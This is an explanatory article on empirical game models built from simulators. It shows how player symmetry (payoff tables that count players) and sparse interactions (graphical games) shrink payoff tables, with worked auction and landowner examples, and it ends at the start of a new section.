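# Using player symmetry and sparse interactions to shrink empirical game models

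## Empirical games and the growth of the payoff table

An empirical game is a game-theoretic model whose payoffs an analyst estimates by running a simulator. Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do, and textbook analyses start from an explicit payoff function. For many auctions, markets and computer networks, nobody can write that function down, but programmers can simulate the situation. The analyst runs the simulator on chosen combinations of strategies, averages the payoffs, and analyses the resulting table as an ordinary game. The table grows exponentially with the number of players, but it can be made smaller if the players are interchangeable (symmetry) or if each player's payoff depends on only a few of the others (sparsity).

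### Why analysts build games from simulators

Without simulation, a theorist has to reduce a market or a conflict to the few features that equations can handle, and the conclusions then depend on what was left out. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey two decades of work that combines simulation with game theory. A simulator can include complications such as agents of different kinds, hidden information and long sequences of moves. Game theory adds a principled way to identify the behaviour that rational agents would settle on, which simulation alone lacks. The earliest published example they could find is William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, which estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in an auction that decides who joins a supply chain.

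Current work uses the method in much the same way. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether sellers who choose their pricing algorithms rationally would collude. A strategy in their game is a pretrained pricing policy together with a rule for updating it during play. No formula gives the profit of one such strategy against another, so they ran the strategies against each other. When the sellers had equal costs, every family of algorithms they tested had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. In network security, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, treat whole neural-network controllers as the strategies of an attacker and a defender. They can find each side's payoff for a pair of controllers only by running the simulated network under both.

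### Payoffs, equilibrium and regret

In a game with $n$ players, each player $i$ has a set $S_i$ of strategies, which are complete plans of play. A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ assigns each player one strategy, and the payoff $u_i(s)$ measures how well player $i$ does in that profile. The normal form of the game lists every player's payoff in every profile. Wellman and colleagues illustrate it with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. Each cell of the game's payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

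| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and its support is the set of strategies with positive probability. Suppose both people toss a fair coin. To judge the coin toss, the row player needs to know what each concert would bring against an opponent who is tossing a coin. That quantity is the deviation payoff, the expected payoff to one player who plays a given strategy while all the others follow a given mixed profile:

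$$u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \sum_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(s_j)$$

Here $s_{-i}$ ranges over all combinations of the other players' strategies. The row player's expected payoff is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ from Bach and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ from Stravinsky. The expected payoff from the coin toss is the average of these two, weighted by the player's own probabilities, $u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{s_i} \sigma_i(s_i)\, u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) = 1.25$.

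Regret is the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \Big[ \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big]$$

The row player would gain $1.5 - 1.25 = 0.25$ by always going to Bach, and the column player would gain the same by always going to Stravinsky, so the regret of the double coin toss is 0.25. A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret. Both players going to Bach is one, and both going to Stravinsky is another. In a third, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5, so both concerts give each player an expected payoff of 1.2. (The survey gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for this equilibrium, which would be right if the payoffs were 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2.) An approximate equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, is a profile whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The coin toss is a 0.25-Nash equilibrium,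 and whether that is close enough depends on the scale of the payoffs.

In practice, solvers rely mostly on deviation payoffs. A solver can use them to compute regret, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023) point out in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* that many algorithms for finding equilibria of games with interchangeable players need nothing else.

### The loop

Analysts rarely build an empirical game in one pass. They usually pick some strategies, simulate profiles of them, estimate the payoffs, solve the estimated game, and use the solution to decide what to add. The survey illustrates each step with a running example in which three bidders compete for three goods, auctioned one after another. The highest sealed bid wins each good, and the winner pays that bid. A full strategy would specify a bid after every possible history, and there are far too many histories to cover. Wellman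 and colleagues therefore use a simple rule in which a bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of those already won, then bids a fixed fraction of that amount. Fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give three strategies.

The next step is to query the simulator. Each query runs it once on a chosen profile and returns a possibly noisy payoff for every player. In the auction example, the noise comes mainly from randomly drawing each bidder's values for the goods. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) formally states the usual assumption that the samples are unbiased, so their average approaches the true expected payoff as the runs accumulate. The auction estimates are averages over 10,000 runs of each distinct profile.

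The estimated game is then easy to solve. If all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5, and one who switched alone would earn 44.2 at 0.5 or 28.9 at 0.7. This is the only pure profile with zero regret, but the profile in which all three use 0.5 comes very close. Each bidder there earns 36.8 and could earn 36.9 by dropping to 0.3, so an error of a tenth or two in either average would be enough to produce a second equilibrium. A standard bound, which Lanier and colleagues credit to Karl Tuyls and co-workers, limits the effect of such errors. If every estimated payoff is within $\tau$ of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated game has regret at most $2\tau$ in the true game, because a deviation may be worth up to $\tau$ more than estimated and the equilibrium up to $\tau$ less.

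The equilibrium fraction of 0.3 is the lowest of the three, so nearby fractions are worth testing next. The survey reports a run with 0.4, which earns 50.48 against two opponents at 0.3, still less than 51.5. Whether a fraction below 0.3 would earn more remains open. Adding strategies gives a player new ways to deviate and removes none, so it can raise a profile's regret but never lower it. A regret of zero is therefore relative to the strategies in the model.

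Many analysts now automate this last step. In policy-space response oracles, the procedure that Lanier and colleagues build on, reinforcement learning trains a new strategy for each player to do as well as possible against the opponent's current equilibrium mixture. Each round adds the new strategies to the players' sets, which enlarges the payoff table, and the simulator fills in the missing payoffs. The loop repeats until training yields no improvement.

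### How large the table gets

If each of $n$ players has $m$ strategies, there are $m^n$ strategy profiles. Each profile has one payoff per player, so the normal form contains $n \times m^n$ numbers. If the strategy sets differ in size, the count is $n$ times the product of the sizes. Almost all work on empirical games has used the normal form, according to *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023).

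The auction with three bidders and three strategies has $3^3 = 27$ profiles and 81 payoffs, and a person could check it by hand. Keep the three strategies and raise the number of bidders to twenty:

| | 3 players, 3 strategies | 20 players, 3 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles, $m^n$ | 27 | 3,486,784,401 |
| Payoffs, $n \times m^n$ | 81 | 69,735,688,020 |
| Terms in one deviation payoff, $m^{n-1}$ | 9 | 1,162,261,467 |

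Each extra player multiplies the number of profiles by $m$. An extra strategy adds $(m+1)^n - m^n$ profiles, which is 37 in the three-player auction and about 1.1 trillion with twenty players. With two players, the number of profiles grows only quadratically in $m$, so a loop that keeps generating new strategies is workable.

### Queries, storage and computation

The rows of the table correspond to three different costs, and a method that cuts one of them deeply may barely touch another.

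Simulator queries are usually the first bottleneck. Lanier and colleagues report that solving a two-player matrix game takes milliseconds, while estimating a single payoff takes many full runs of the simulator. In a supply-chain trading competition that Wellman and colleagues describe, one sample took seven hours of processor time. At that speed, one processor would need about 2.8 million years to run every profile once in a game where twenty players each have three strategies.

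Noise multiplies the bill, but it is the smaller part of the problem. Let $K$ be the number of payoffs in the game, $c$ the range over which payoffs can vary, and $\delta$ the risk of failure the analyst will accept. The survey gives a bound, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, on the number of runs per profile that suffices to bring every estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth:

$$r \geq \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

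For an error of one hundredth of the payoff range and a 5 per cent risk of failure, this comes to about 40,000 runs per profile in the three-player game and about 143,000 in the twenty-player one. The runs per profile depend on the size of the game only through a logarithm, so they grow by a factor of 3.5 from the smaller game to the larger, while the number of profiles grows by a factor of 129 million. In the supply-chain study, correcting the samples for random swings in consumer demand cut the simulation needed by up to half, but corrections of that kind cannot make up for billions of profiles.

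Storage is proportional to the number of payoffs. One query returns payoffs for all $n$ players, so the table holds $n$ payoffs for each profile simulated. At eight bytes per number, the twenty-player table takes about 558 gigabytes, which is expensive but possible. Storage is the least worrying of the three requirements here.

A solver must compute expected payoffs under mixed strategies from the stored payoffs. If every player puts some probability on every strategy, each deviation payoff is a sum over all $m^{n-1}$ combinations of the other players' choices. Computing these sums for every strategy of every player reads each of the $n \times m^n$ stored numbers once, and the solver has to repeat this each time it adjusts the mixture. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman measure the running time of searches that start from 100 mixtures and take 1,000 steps from each. On the unstructured twenty-player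 table, such a search would read some 70 billion numbers 100,000 times.

An analyst does not always need the whole table. Confirming that a pure profile is an equilibrium requires simulating only that profile and every profile in which one player deviates, or 41 profiles in the twenty-player game. Mixed profiles require far more simulation. If all twenty players mix over the same two strategies, the check needs the $2^{20}$ profiles inside the support, plus the $20 \times 2^{19}$ in which one player switches to the third strategy, about 11.5 million in total. Both counts assume that the candidate has already been found.

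### Symmetry and sparsity in plain words

All $n \times m^n$ payoffs are needed only if each change in any player's strategy might affect each player's payoff differently, which is seldom the case in real situations.

Suppose twenty commuters each choose one of three roads into town. If they drive similar cars and want the same thing, a commuter's travel time depends on how many others are on each road, not on who they are. This game is symmetric, meaning that the players have the same strategies and payoff function, and only the number of players choosing each strategy matters. The three-bidder auction is also symmetric, so simulating ten profiles was enough to fill in all 27. Payoff tables for symmetric games can therefore list how many players choose each strategy instead of what each player chooses.

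In a sparse game, each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives the example of landowners along a road who each choose one of three things to build. A factory next door makes a house less desirable, but buildings half a mile away don't matter, so a landowner's payoff depends only on their own building, those of the neighbours on either side, and the one across the road. With ten plots on each side of the road, there are again twenty players with three strategies each. The payoff table has $3^4 = 81$ entries for a landowner in the middle of a row and 27 for one at the end, so the whole game takes 1,404 numbers instead of 70 billion. Graphical games are the standard way to store these small tables.

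The landowner example also shows that the amounts of simulation, storage and computation a game needs can differ widely. Simulating one profile fills a cell in each of the twenty tables. An analyst who knows the layout can sort the plots into four groups so that each plot and its neighbours all fall in different groups, let every member of a group build the same thing, and run the $3^4$ combinations. Those 81 profiles cover every cell of every table, so there are far fewer profiles to simulate than payoffs to store. A deviation payoff becomes a sum of at most 27 terms.

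A game can be symmetric or sparse without being both. Each commuter slows down everyone else on the same road, so the commuters' game is symmetric but not at all sparse. The landowners' game is sparse but not symmetric, because each landowner cares a great deal which of the other nineteen builds the factory.

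## Payoff tables that count players instead of naming them

Analysts have stored symmetric empirical games as counts since 2002, when a group at IBM that included William Walsh introduced the heuristic payoff table. The group was studying automated pricing and bidding in games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Listed player by player, a game of that size has 70 billion payoffs. The table records only how many agents use each strategy and what each strategy earns, which takes 231 rows for the same game. Its name comes from the strategies, which were heuristics, or rules of thumb, for pricing and bidding. Wellman and colleagues credit the group's 2002 paper as the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation.

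### Which players are interchangeable

A symmetric game is an anonymous game in which all players share one payoff function. A game is anonymous if all players have the same strategies and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others choose each strategy. Players in an anonymous game may still want different things. For example, commuters who care only about the traffic on each road, but who put different values on a lost minute, are in an anonymous game that isn't symmetric. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) define a game as symmetric if shuffling the strategies among the players shuffles the payoffs in the same way. If two commuters swap roads, they swap travel times, and nobody else's travel time changes.

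Compact tables are possible because players need not tell the other players apart. *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, by Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, sorts games with this feature into four classes, depending on whether all players have the same payoff function and whether players can distinguish themselves from the rest. Commuters do distinguish themselves, because a driver's journey time depends on which road that driver takes as well as on how many cars take each road. If it depended only on the tally of cars, commuters with a common payoff function would all have the same journey time in every profile. The tables described here are for games in which a player's own choice matters separately from the tally.

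Many markets are only partly symmetric, because buyers resemble each other, as do sellers, but a buyer cannot take a seller's place. A role-symmetric game divides the players into groups called roles, and players within a role are interchangeable. A player's payoff depends on their role and strategy, and on how many of the other players in each role choose each strategy. A game with one role is fully symmetric, and any game is role-symmetric if each player has their own role.

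### Counting the profiles

In a symmetric game with $n$ players and $m$ strategies, a profile is a list of $m$ counts that add up to $n$. To see how many such lists there are, draw a dot for each player and use $m-1$ bars to separate the strategies. In the three-bidder auction, with its bidding fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the drawing •• | • | means that two bidders use 0.3, one uses 0.5 and nobody uses 0.7. Each arrangement of dots and bars gives one profile, and each profile has one arrangement. The number of profiles is therefore the number of ways to choose which of the $n+m-1$ positions hold dots:

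$$\binom{n+m-1}{n} = \frac{(n+m-1)!}{n!\,(m-1)!}$$

For the auction this is $5!/(3!\,2!) = 10$. The complete heuristic payoff table, with the estimates that Wellman and colleagues obtained, fits in ten lines:

| Bidders at 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 0.7 | Ordinary profiles covered | Payoff to 0.3 | to 0.5 | to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
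| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | – | – | 22.0 |

The fourth column, which isn't part of the format, gives the number of ordinary profiles each row covers. When all three bidders use the same fraction, there is one. When two use one fraction and the third uses another, there are three, because any of the bidders could be the odd one out. When all three use different fractions, there are six. The column adds up to 27.

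A dash marks a strategy that nobody uses in that profile, which leaves 18 payoffs to estimate where the normal form has 81. The general count follows from the same drawing. Fix one player's strategy, and the other $n-1$ players can spread themselves over the strategies in $\binom{n+m-2}{n-1}$ ways, so the table holds

$$m \binom{n+m-2}{n-1}$$

payoffs, or $3 \times 6 = 18$ in the auction. Each run also provides more data per payoff than before. When two bidders use 0.3, one run returns two samples of the same expected payoff, and the analyst can average them, although samples from a single auction are not independent.

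To see what a bidder would gain by switching strategies, an analyst moves one bidder from one count to another and looks up the new row. A bidder at 0.7 would do better at 0.5 whatever the other two do. Once 0.7 is eliminated, 0.3 always beats 0.5. The estimated game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is therefore the profile in which all three use 0.3.

The conclusion doesn't hold with two more bidders. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a five-player version of the auction, in which a bidder earns 37.6 when everyone uses 0.3 but could get 39.2 by switching to 0.5. The five-player table has 21 profiles instead of 243.

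### How far the saving goes

| Players | Strategies | Profiles listed by player | Profiles listed by count | Payoffs listed by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 28 | 63 |
| 20 | 3 | 3,486,784,401 | 231 | 630 |
| 15 | 15 | about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 77,558,760 | 601,749,000 |

Tuyls and colleagues illustrate this with six players, but the saving is larger with twenty. At seven hours per run, as in the supply-chain trading competition, one processor could run every profile once in 67 days when players are counted, compared with 2.8 million years when they are named.

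With three strategies the number of profiles is $(n+1)(n+2)/2$, which grows with the square of the number of players. A hundred players need 5,151 profiles. Growth is polynomial for any fixed number of strategies, so symmetry removes the exponential dependence on the number of players. Symmetry helps much less when the numbers of players and strategies rise together, because the count is still exponential in the smaller of the two. In the bottom row of the table, symmetry divides the number of profiles by more than five billion, but running each remaining profile once would still take 62,000 years at seven hours per run.

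This matters when analysts repeatedly solve a game, add a strategy and solve it again. Adding a fourth strategy to the twenty-player game requires 1,540 new profiles, which is tedious but feasible, but adding a fifteenth strategy to a fifteen-player game requires 40 million. For tables of that size, analysts have mostly turned to approximations, such as replacing many players with a few.

For a role-symmetric game, the analyst counts each role separately and multiplies. If role $r$ has $n_r$ players and $m_r$ strategies, the number of profiles is

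$$\prod_r \binom{n_r + m_r - 1}{n_r}$$

Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers each choose between two strategies. The number of buyers using their first strategy can be anything from zero to ten, and so can the number of sellers, which gives $11 \times 11 = 121$ profiles. The normal form has $2^{20}$ profiles, a little over a million. The number of payoffs falls from about 21 million to 440.

Dividing the players into more roles makes the payoff table larger. With two strategies each, 20 players have 21 profiles if all are interchangeable, 121 if they are split into two equal roles, 1,296 with four equal roles and 59,049 with ten. An analyst who can justify treating two kinds of trader as one therefore has a strong incentive to do so.

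### Deviation payoffs from counts

In the normal form, a deviation payoff is a sum over every combination of named opponents. A count table allows a much shorter sum, over opponent configurations, each of which is a count $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$ of how many of the other players choose each strategy. Write $v_a(c)$ for the payoff to strategy $a$ against configuration $c$, and $\sigma(b)$ for the probability that the mixture gives to strategy $b$. The deviation payoff to $a$ is then

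$$u_a(\sigma) = \sum_c v_a(c)\; \frac{(n-1)!}{c_1!\, c_2! \cdots c_m!}\; \prod_b \sigma(b)^{c_b}$$

The product at the end is the probability that particular named opponents make particular choices. The fraction in front of it, a multinomial coefficient, is the number of ways to assign those choices to the $n-1$ opponents. The value $v_a(c)$ is the payoff to $a$ in the table row for $c$ with one more player at $a$.

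Take a bidder who uses 0.3 in the three-player auction while both opponents pick one of the three fractions at random. Each ordered pair of choices has probability 1/9. The opponents can both use the same fraction in one way, and can split between two given fractions in two ways, so

$$u_{0.3} = \frac{51.5 + 36.9 + 28.0}{9} + \frac{2\,(44.7 + 39.8 + 32.0)}{9} = 38.82$$

The same calculation gives 37.17 for 0.5 and 25.50 for 0.7. A bidder who also chooses at random expects the average of the three, 33.83, and would gain 4.99 by always using 0.3, which is the regret of the random mixture. Each sum here has six terms, where the normal form needs nine. With twenty players it has 210, where the normal form needs over a billion. (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman speed this up further by storing the payoffs under opponent configurations in the first place.)

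A published version of this calculation weights the rows incorrectly. Tuyls and colleagues take the probability of each row when all $n$ players draw their strategies from the mixture, weight the payoffs to $a$ by those probabilities, and divide by the chance that at least one player uses $a$. Wellman and colleagues give the same expression as an alternative to the formula above, but the two are not equivalent. The alternative gives the average payoff to $a$ in rows where at least one player uses it, which puts too little weight on rows where many players use it. For the random mixture in the auction, it gives 36.41 for 0.3 and 37.23 for 0.5, which ranks the two strategies in the wrong order. Multiplying each row's probability by the number of players who use $a$, and dividing by $n\,\sigma(a)$ instead, corrects the weights.

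### Searching for an equilibrium with replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics began as a model of evolution, in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common in a population. It also serves as a simple way to search for symmetric equilibria. The solver picks a starting mixture, computes the deviation payoff to each strategy, and multiplies each strategy's probability by its payoff relative to the average. In the version that Wiedenbeck and Brinkman use, the new probability of strategy $a$ is

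$$\sigma'(a) = \frac{\sigma(a)\, u_a(\sigma)}{\sum_b \sigma(b)\, u_b(\sigma)}$$

In the auction, the first step from the random mixture changes the probabilities of playing 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from a third each to 0.383, 0.366 and 0.251. The probability of 0.7 keeps falling relative to that of 0.5, because 0.5 earns more against every configuration. Once 0.7 is rarely played, the probability of 0.5 falls relative to that of 0.3 in the same way, and the search converges on everyone using 0.3. The rule requires nonnegative payoffs. Adding the same constant to every payoff ensures this without changing the equilibria, although a large constant makes the steps smaller. Wellman and colleagues give a version with a learning rate that controls the step size directly.

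The method can cycle without settling. It can also settle on a mixture that isn't an equilibrium, because a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero when multiplied. If all three bidders start with the strategy 0.7, they stay there and earn 22.0 each, though any one of them could earn 29.9 by switching to 0.5. Solvers therefore start from mixtures that include every strategy and compute the regret of whatever the search returns.

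Replicator dynamics is quick enough to run from many starting points, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend pairing it with gradient descent, which adjusts the mixture to shrink the total gain available from deviating. On an example with 100 players and three strategies, both methods found the same three equilibria, replicator dynamics alone found two more, and gradient descent alone found another six. An analyst who ran only one method, or ran it only once, could easily mistake one of many equilibria for the solution of the game. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman also tried fictitious play, in which players repeatedly best-respond to the past frequencies of each other's choices, and judge it ineffective on large symmetric games.

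### What a symmetric equilibrium leaves out

Both searches cover only symmetric mixed profiles, in which all players use the same probabilities. The multinomial formula applies only to these profiles because it requires every opponent to have the same chance of choosing each strategy. The restriction also makes the search space far smaller. With three strategies and twenty players, describing a common mixture takes two numbers, while describing a separate mixture for each player takes forty.

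John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, though players may have to randomise, so an analyst who looks only for symmetric equilibria knows that at least one exists. Reeves (2005), in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, gives a short proof modelled on Nash's. For any mixture that all players use, let $g_s$ be the amount that one player would gain by switching to strategy $s$, or zero if switching would not help. Add $g_s$ to the probability of each strategy and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. This operation is a continuous map from mixtures to mixtures, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one mixture unchanged. In that mixture, consider the strategy with the lowest payoff among those played with positive probability. Its payoff is no higher than the average, so its $g_s$ is zero, and rescaling would shrink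 its probability if any other strategy offered a gain. Since its probability is unchanged, no strategy offers a gain, and the mixture is an equilibrium.

Nash's theorem guarantees a symmetric equilibrium only for finite symmetric games. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Fey 2012) gives two examples of such games, both of which must have infinitely many strategies by Nash's theorem. An empirical game is always finite, so the guarantee covers the estimated table, but it need not extend to the simulator behind it, where bidders may be free to name any price.

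*Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) shows that a symmetric game with only two strategies must also have a pure equilibrium. The argument can be followed on a count table, starting with everyone on the second strategy. If that isn't an equilibrium, some player gains by moving to the first strategy and then has no reason to move back. If the new profile isn't an equilibrium either, another player must gain by moving from the second strategy to the first. This continues until the players reach an equilibrium or everyone is on the first strategy with no reason to leave. The result can fail with three strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

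The pure equilibrium may be asymmetric, and then the restriction can be expensive. Reeves gives the example of a two-player game in which each player receives 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one player chooses A, the other chooses B, and each receives a payoff of 1. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses A or B with equal probability, so they match half the time and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. Replicator dynamics reaches this symmetric equilibrium in one step from any mixture that includes both strategies, so it never reaches the pure equilibria, where payoffs are twice as high.

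The coin toss is also unstable. Neither player can gain by changing alone, but both gain if one plays A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, because they then choose differently with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022) generalises this to games in which all players receive the same payoff. The best symmetric profile is an equilibrium, so no player can gain by deviating alone. In a broad class of these games, excluding degenerate cases, players can gain from small joint deviations exactly when at least one of them is randomising.

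How often a search limited to symmetric equilibria falls short depends on the game. In symmetric two-player zero-sum games, the limit does not lower either player's payoff, because *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games* shows that every equilibrium gives both players zero. *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* shows that when two players have many strategies and payoffs are random, a symmetric game has on average about one symmetric pure equilibrium and about one asymmetric. The chance of at least one pure equilibrium approaches 78 per cent and the chance of a symmetric one approaches 63 per cent, so in about one random game in seven the only pure equilibria are asymmetric. Simulated markets are not random games, so these figures are at best a rough guide to practice.

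Wiedenbeck and Brinkman consider symmetric equilibria by far the most compelling solution for a symmetric game, and credit the argument to Cheng and colleagues. They point to the guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, and they also find it more natural for an equilibrium to reflect the symmetry of the game. If the players are identical, any difference in their behaviour needs an explanation from outside the game. Reeves, a co-author of the 2004 paper, adds that such differences are particularly hard to explain when the players meet only once. He also cites Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's argument that programmers of software agents have no need to keep a symmetric equilibrium strategy secret and can publish it for anyone to copy.

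If the twenty commuters choose among three equally good roads, a split of seven, seven and six is an equilibrium, since no driver can find a road with less traffic by switching. But there are 133 million ways to assign the drivers to the roads, even after fixing which road gets six. Strangers who choose simultaneously have no way to settle on one of these assignments, so it is hard to believe a prediction that they will. If all the drivers instead choose at random using the same probabilities, they don't need to agree on who takes which road.

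The argument is much weaker when someone can assign the players different roles. A company running both players in the game above would tell one to play A and the other to play B, and an analyst who reported only the coin toss would understate what the company could earn by half. The argument is also much weaker for players who meet repeatedly and can settle into different habits. Cheng and colleagues' argument concerns what identical, uncoordinated players would plausibly do, and it is no reason to expect high payoffs from symmetric equilibria.

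An analyst can use a count table to look for both symmetric and asymmetric equilibria. The table contains the row with one player on A and one on B, and checking each row for profitable switches reveals every pure equilibrium of either kind. Asymmetric mixed equilibria take more effort to find. One option is to divide identical players into artificial roles and solve for a separate mixture for each role. This needs no new simulation, since the payoffs are already in the table, but the analyst has to decide how many roles to try and how many players to put in each.

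## Compact forms for sparse interactions

Counting how many players choose each action saves no space when every player is different. A row of landowners with different plans and different neighbours has as many roles as players, so its count table is as large as the normal form. Sparsity can still shrink the table, because each landowner's payoff depends on only a few of the others.

### One small table per player

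Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in 2001, in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. A graphical game consists of a graph with one vertex per player, and one payoff table per player. Edges join players who affect each other. A player's neighbourhood $N(i)$ contains the player and everyone joined to them, and the player's table gives a payoff for each combination of strategies inside the neighbourhood:

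$$u_i(s) = u_i\big(s_{N(i)}\big)$$

Salespeople who compete only with colleagues in adjacent regions fit this description, as do computers that balance their load with neighboring machines. Some influences run only one way, so *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) uses arrows instead of plain edges.

As a small illustration, take four plots in a row, where each owner builds either a house or a factory. A house is worth 5 to its owner, less 3 for each factory next door. A factory is worth 3 whatever the neighbours build, except on plot 4, where it is worth 6. The owners at the two ends have one neighbour each:

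| | Neighbour builds a house | Neighbour builds a factory |
|---|---|---|
| **Plot 1: house** | 5 | 2 |
| **Plot 1: factory** | 3 | 3 |
| **Plot 4: house** | 5 | 2 |
| **Plot 4: factory** | 6 | 6 |

The two in the middle have a neighbour on each side, so their tables need a column for every pair of choices, left neighbour first:

| | House, house | House, factory | Factory, house | Factory, factory |
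|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plot 2: house** | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Plot 2: factory** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Plot 3: house** | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Plot 3: factory** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These 24 payoffs specify the whole game, whereas the normal form has $4 \times 2^4 = 64$. The owner of plot 4 does better with a factory whatever is built on plot 3. A house on plot 3 then earns at most 2, so the owner of plot 3 builds a factory too. The same reasoning applies to plot 2 and then to plot 1, so the only equilibrium is four factories.

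The table for plot 1 has no column for plot 4, yet the valuable factory on plot 4 determines what the owner of plot 1 builds. If that factory were worth 3 like the others, four houses would also be an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues write that a player's action may have a global impact, but that the impact travels through local influences. An analyst who stores the neighbourhoods separately therefore still has to solve them together.

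If no neighbourhood has more than $k$ players, the tables hold at most

$$n \times m^k$$

payoffs. (Deligkas and colleagues count only the $d$ other players in a neighbourhood, so they write the exponent as $d+1$.) With 100 players, two strategies and neighbourhoods of six, the total is $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$. The normal form has $100 \times 2^{100}$ payoffs, or about $1.3 \times 10^{32}$. The number of players now enters only as a multiplier, and the exponential growth is confined to $k$.

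One well-connected player can undo the saving. If 99 of the players have neighbourhoods of six but the last depends on 29 others, that player's table alone has $2^{30}$ entries, more than a billion. If every player affects every other, as when commuters share roads, each neighbourhood contains all the players and the graphical game is the same as the normal form.

### Filling the tables by simulation

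As with the landowners, one query of the 100-player game supplies a sample for every player's table. Each table has 64 entries, so covering them all takes at least 64 queries. An analyst who knows the graph can design profiles that cover every table in close to 64 queries. Random profiles require more queries but don't have to be designed.

Suppose that in each query every player chooses a strategy by tossing a fair coin. Six coin tosses determine which entry of a player's table the query samples, so all 64 entries are equally likely. A given entry is missed by one query with probability 63/64, and by $Q$ independent queries with probability $(63/64)^Q$. The expected number of entries still empty is the sum of these probabilities over the whole game:

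$$E(Q) = 6400 \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{Q}$$

Neighbouring players' entries fill up together to some extent, but expectations add regardless, so the formula is exact. Setting it equal to 1 gives

$$Q = \frac{\ln 6400}{\ln (64/63)} = \frac{8.764}{0.01575} \approx 557$$

After about 560 queries, roughly one of the 6,400 entries is still unseen on average, and the typical entry has almost nine samples. After about 750 queries, the expected number of unseen entries falls to 0.05, so the chance that any entry is unseen is at most 5 per cent.

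The same calculation for other games shows where the cost comes from. In general, $Q$ is close to $m^k \ln(n\,m^k)$.

| Players | Strategies | Neighbourhood size | Payoffs | Queries that leave one entry unseen on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 6,400 | 560 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 64,000 | 700 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 72,900 | 8,200 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 102,400 | 11,800 |

Having ten times as many players increases the number of queries needed by only a quarter, because each query also returns the extra players' payoffs. Adding four more neighbours multiplies the number of queries by 21.

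If the simulator is free of noise, one sample of each entry is enough. Otherwise each entry needs many samples. By the Hoeffding bound from the opening section, bringing all 6,400 estimates within a hundredth of the payoff range, with a 5 per cent risk of failure, takes about 62,000 samples per entry. Each query samples only one of the 64 entries in each table, so the analyst needs about four million queries. If an error of a tenth of the range is acceptable, about 40,000 queries are enough. Noise accounts for by far the larger part of the query count here, whereas it accounted for the smaller part in the normal form.

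In *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, Li and Wellman (2020) tested a game in which a hundred voters each chose one of two parties. A voter's payoff depended on a personal preference and on the share of neighbours who voted the same way. They allowed neighbourhoods of up to six and used 1,000 queries. If the profiles are uniformly random, the chance that 1,000 queries leave any table entry unfilled is about one in a thousand. Their algorithm's task was harder than filling tables because it also had to learn the graph from the payoffs.

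### Adding up pairwise games

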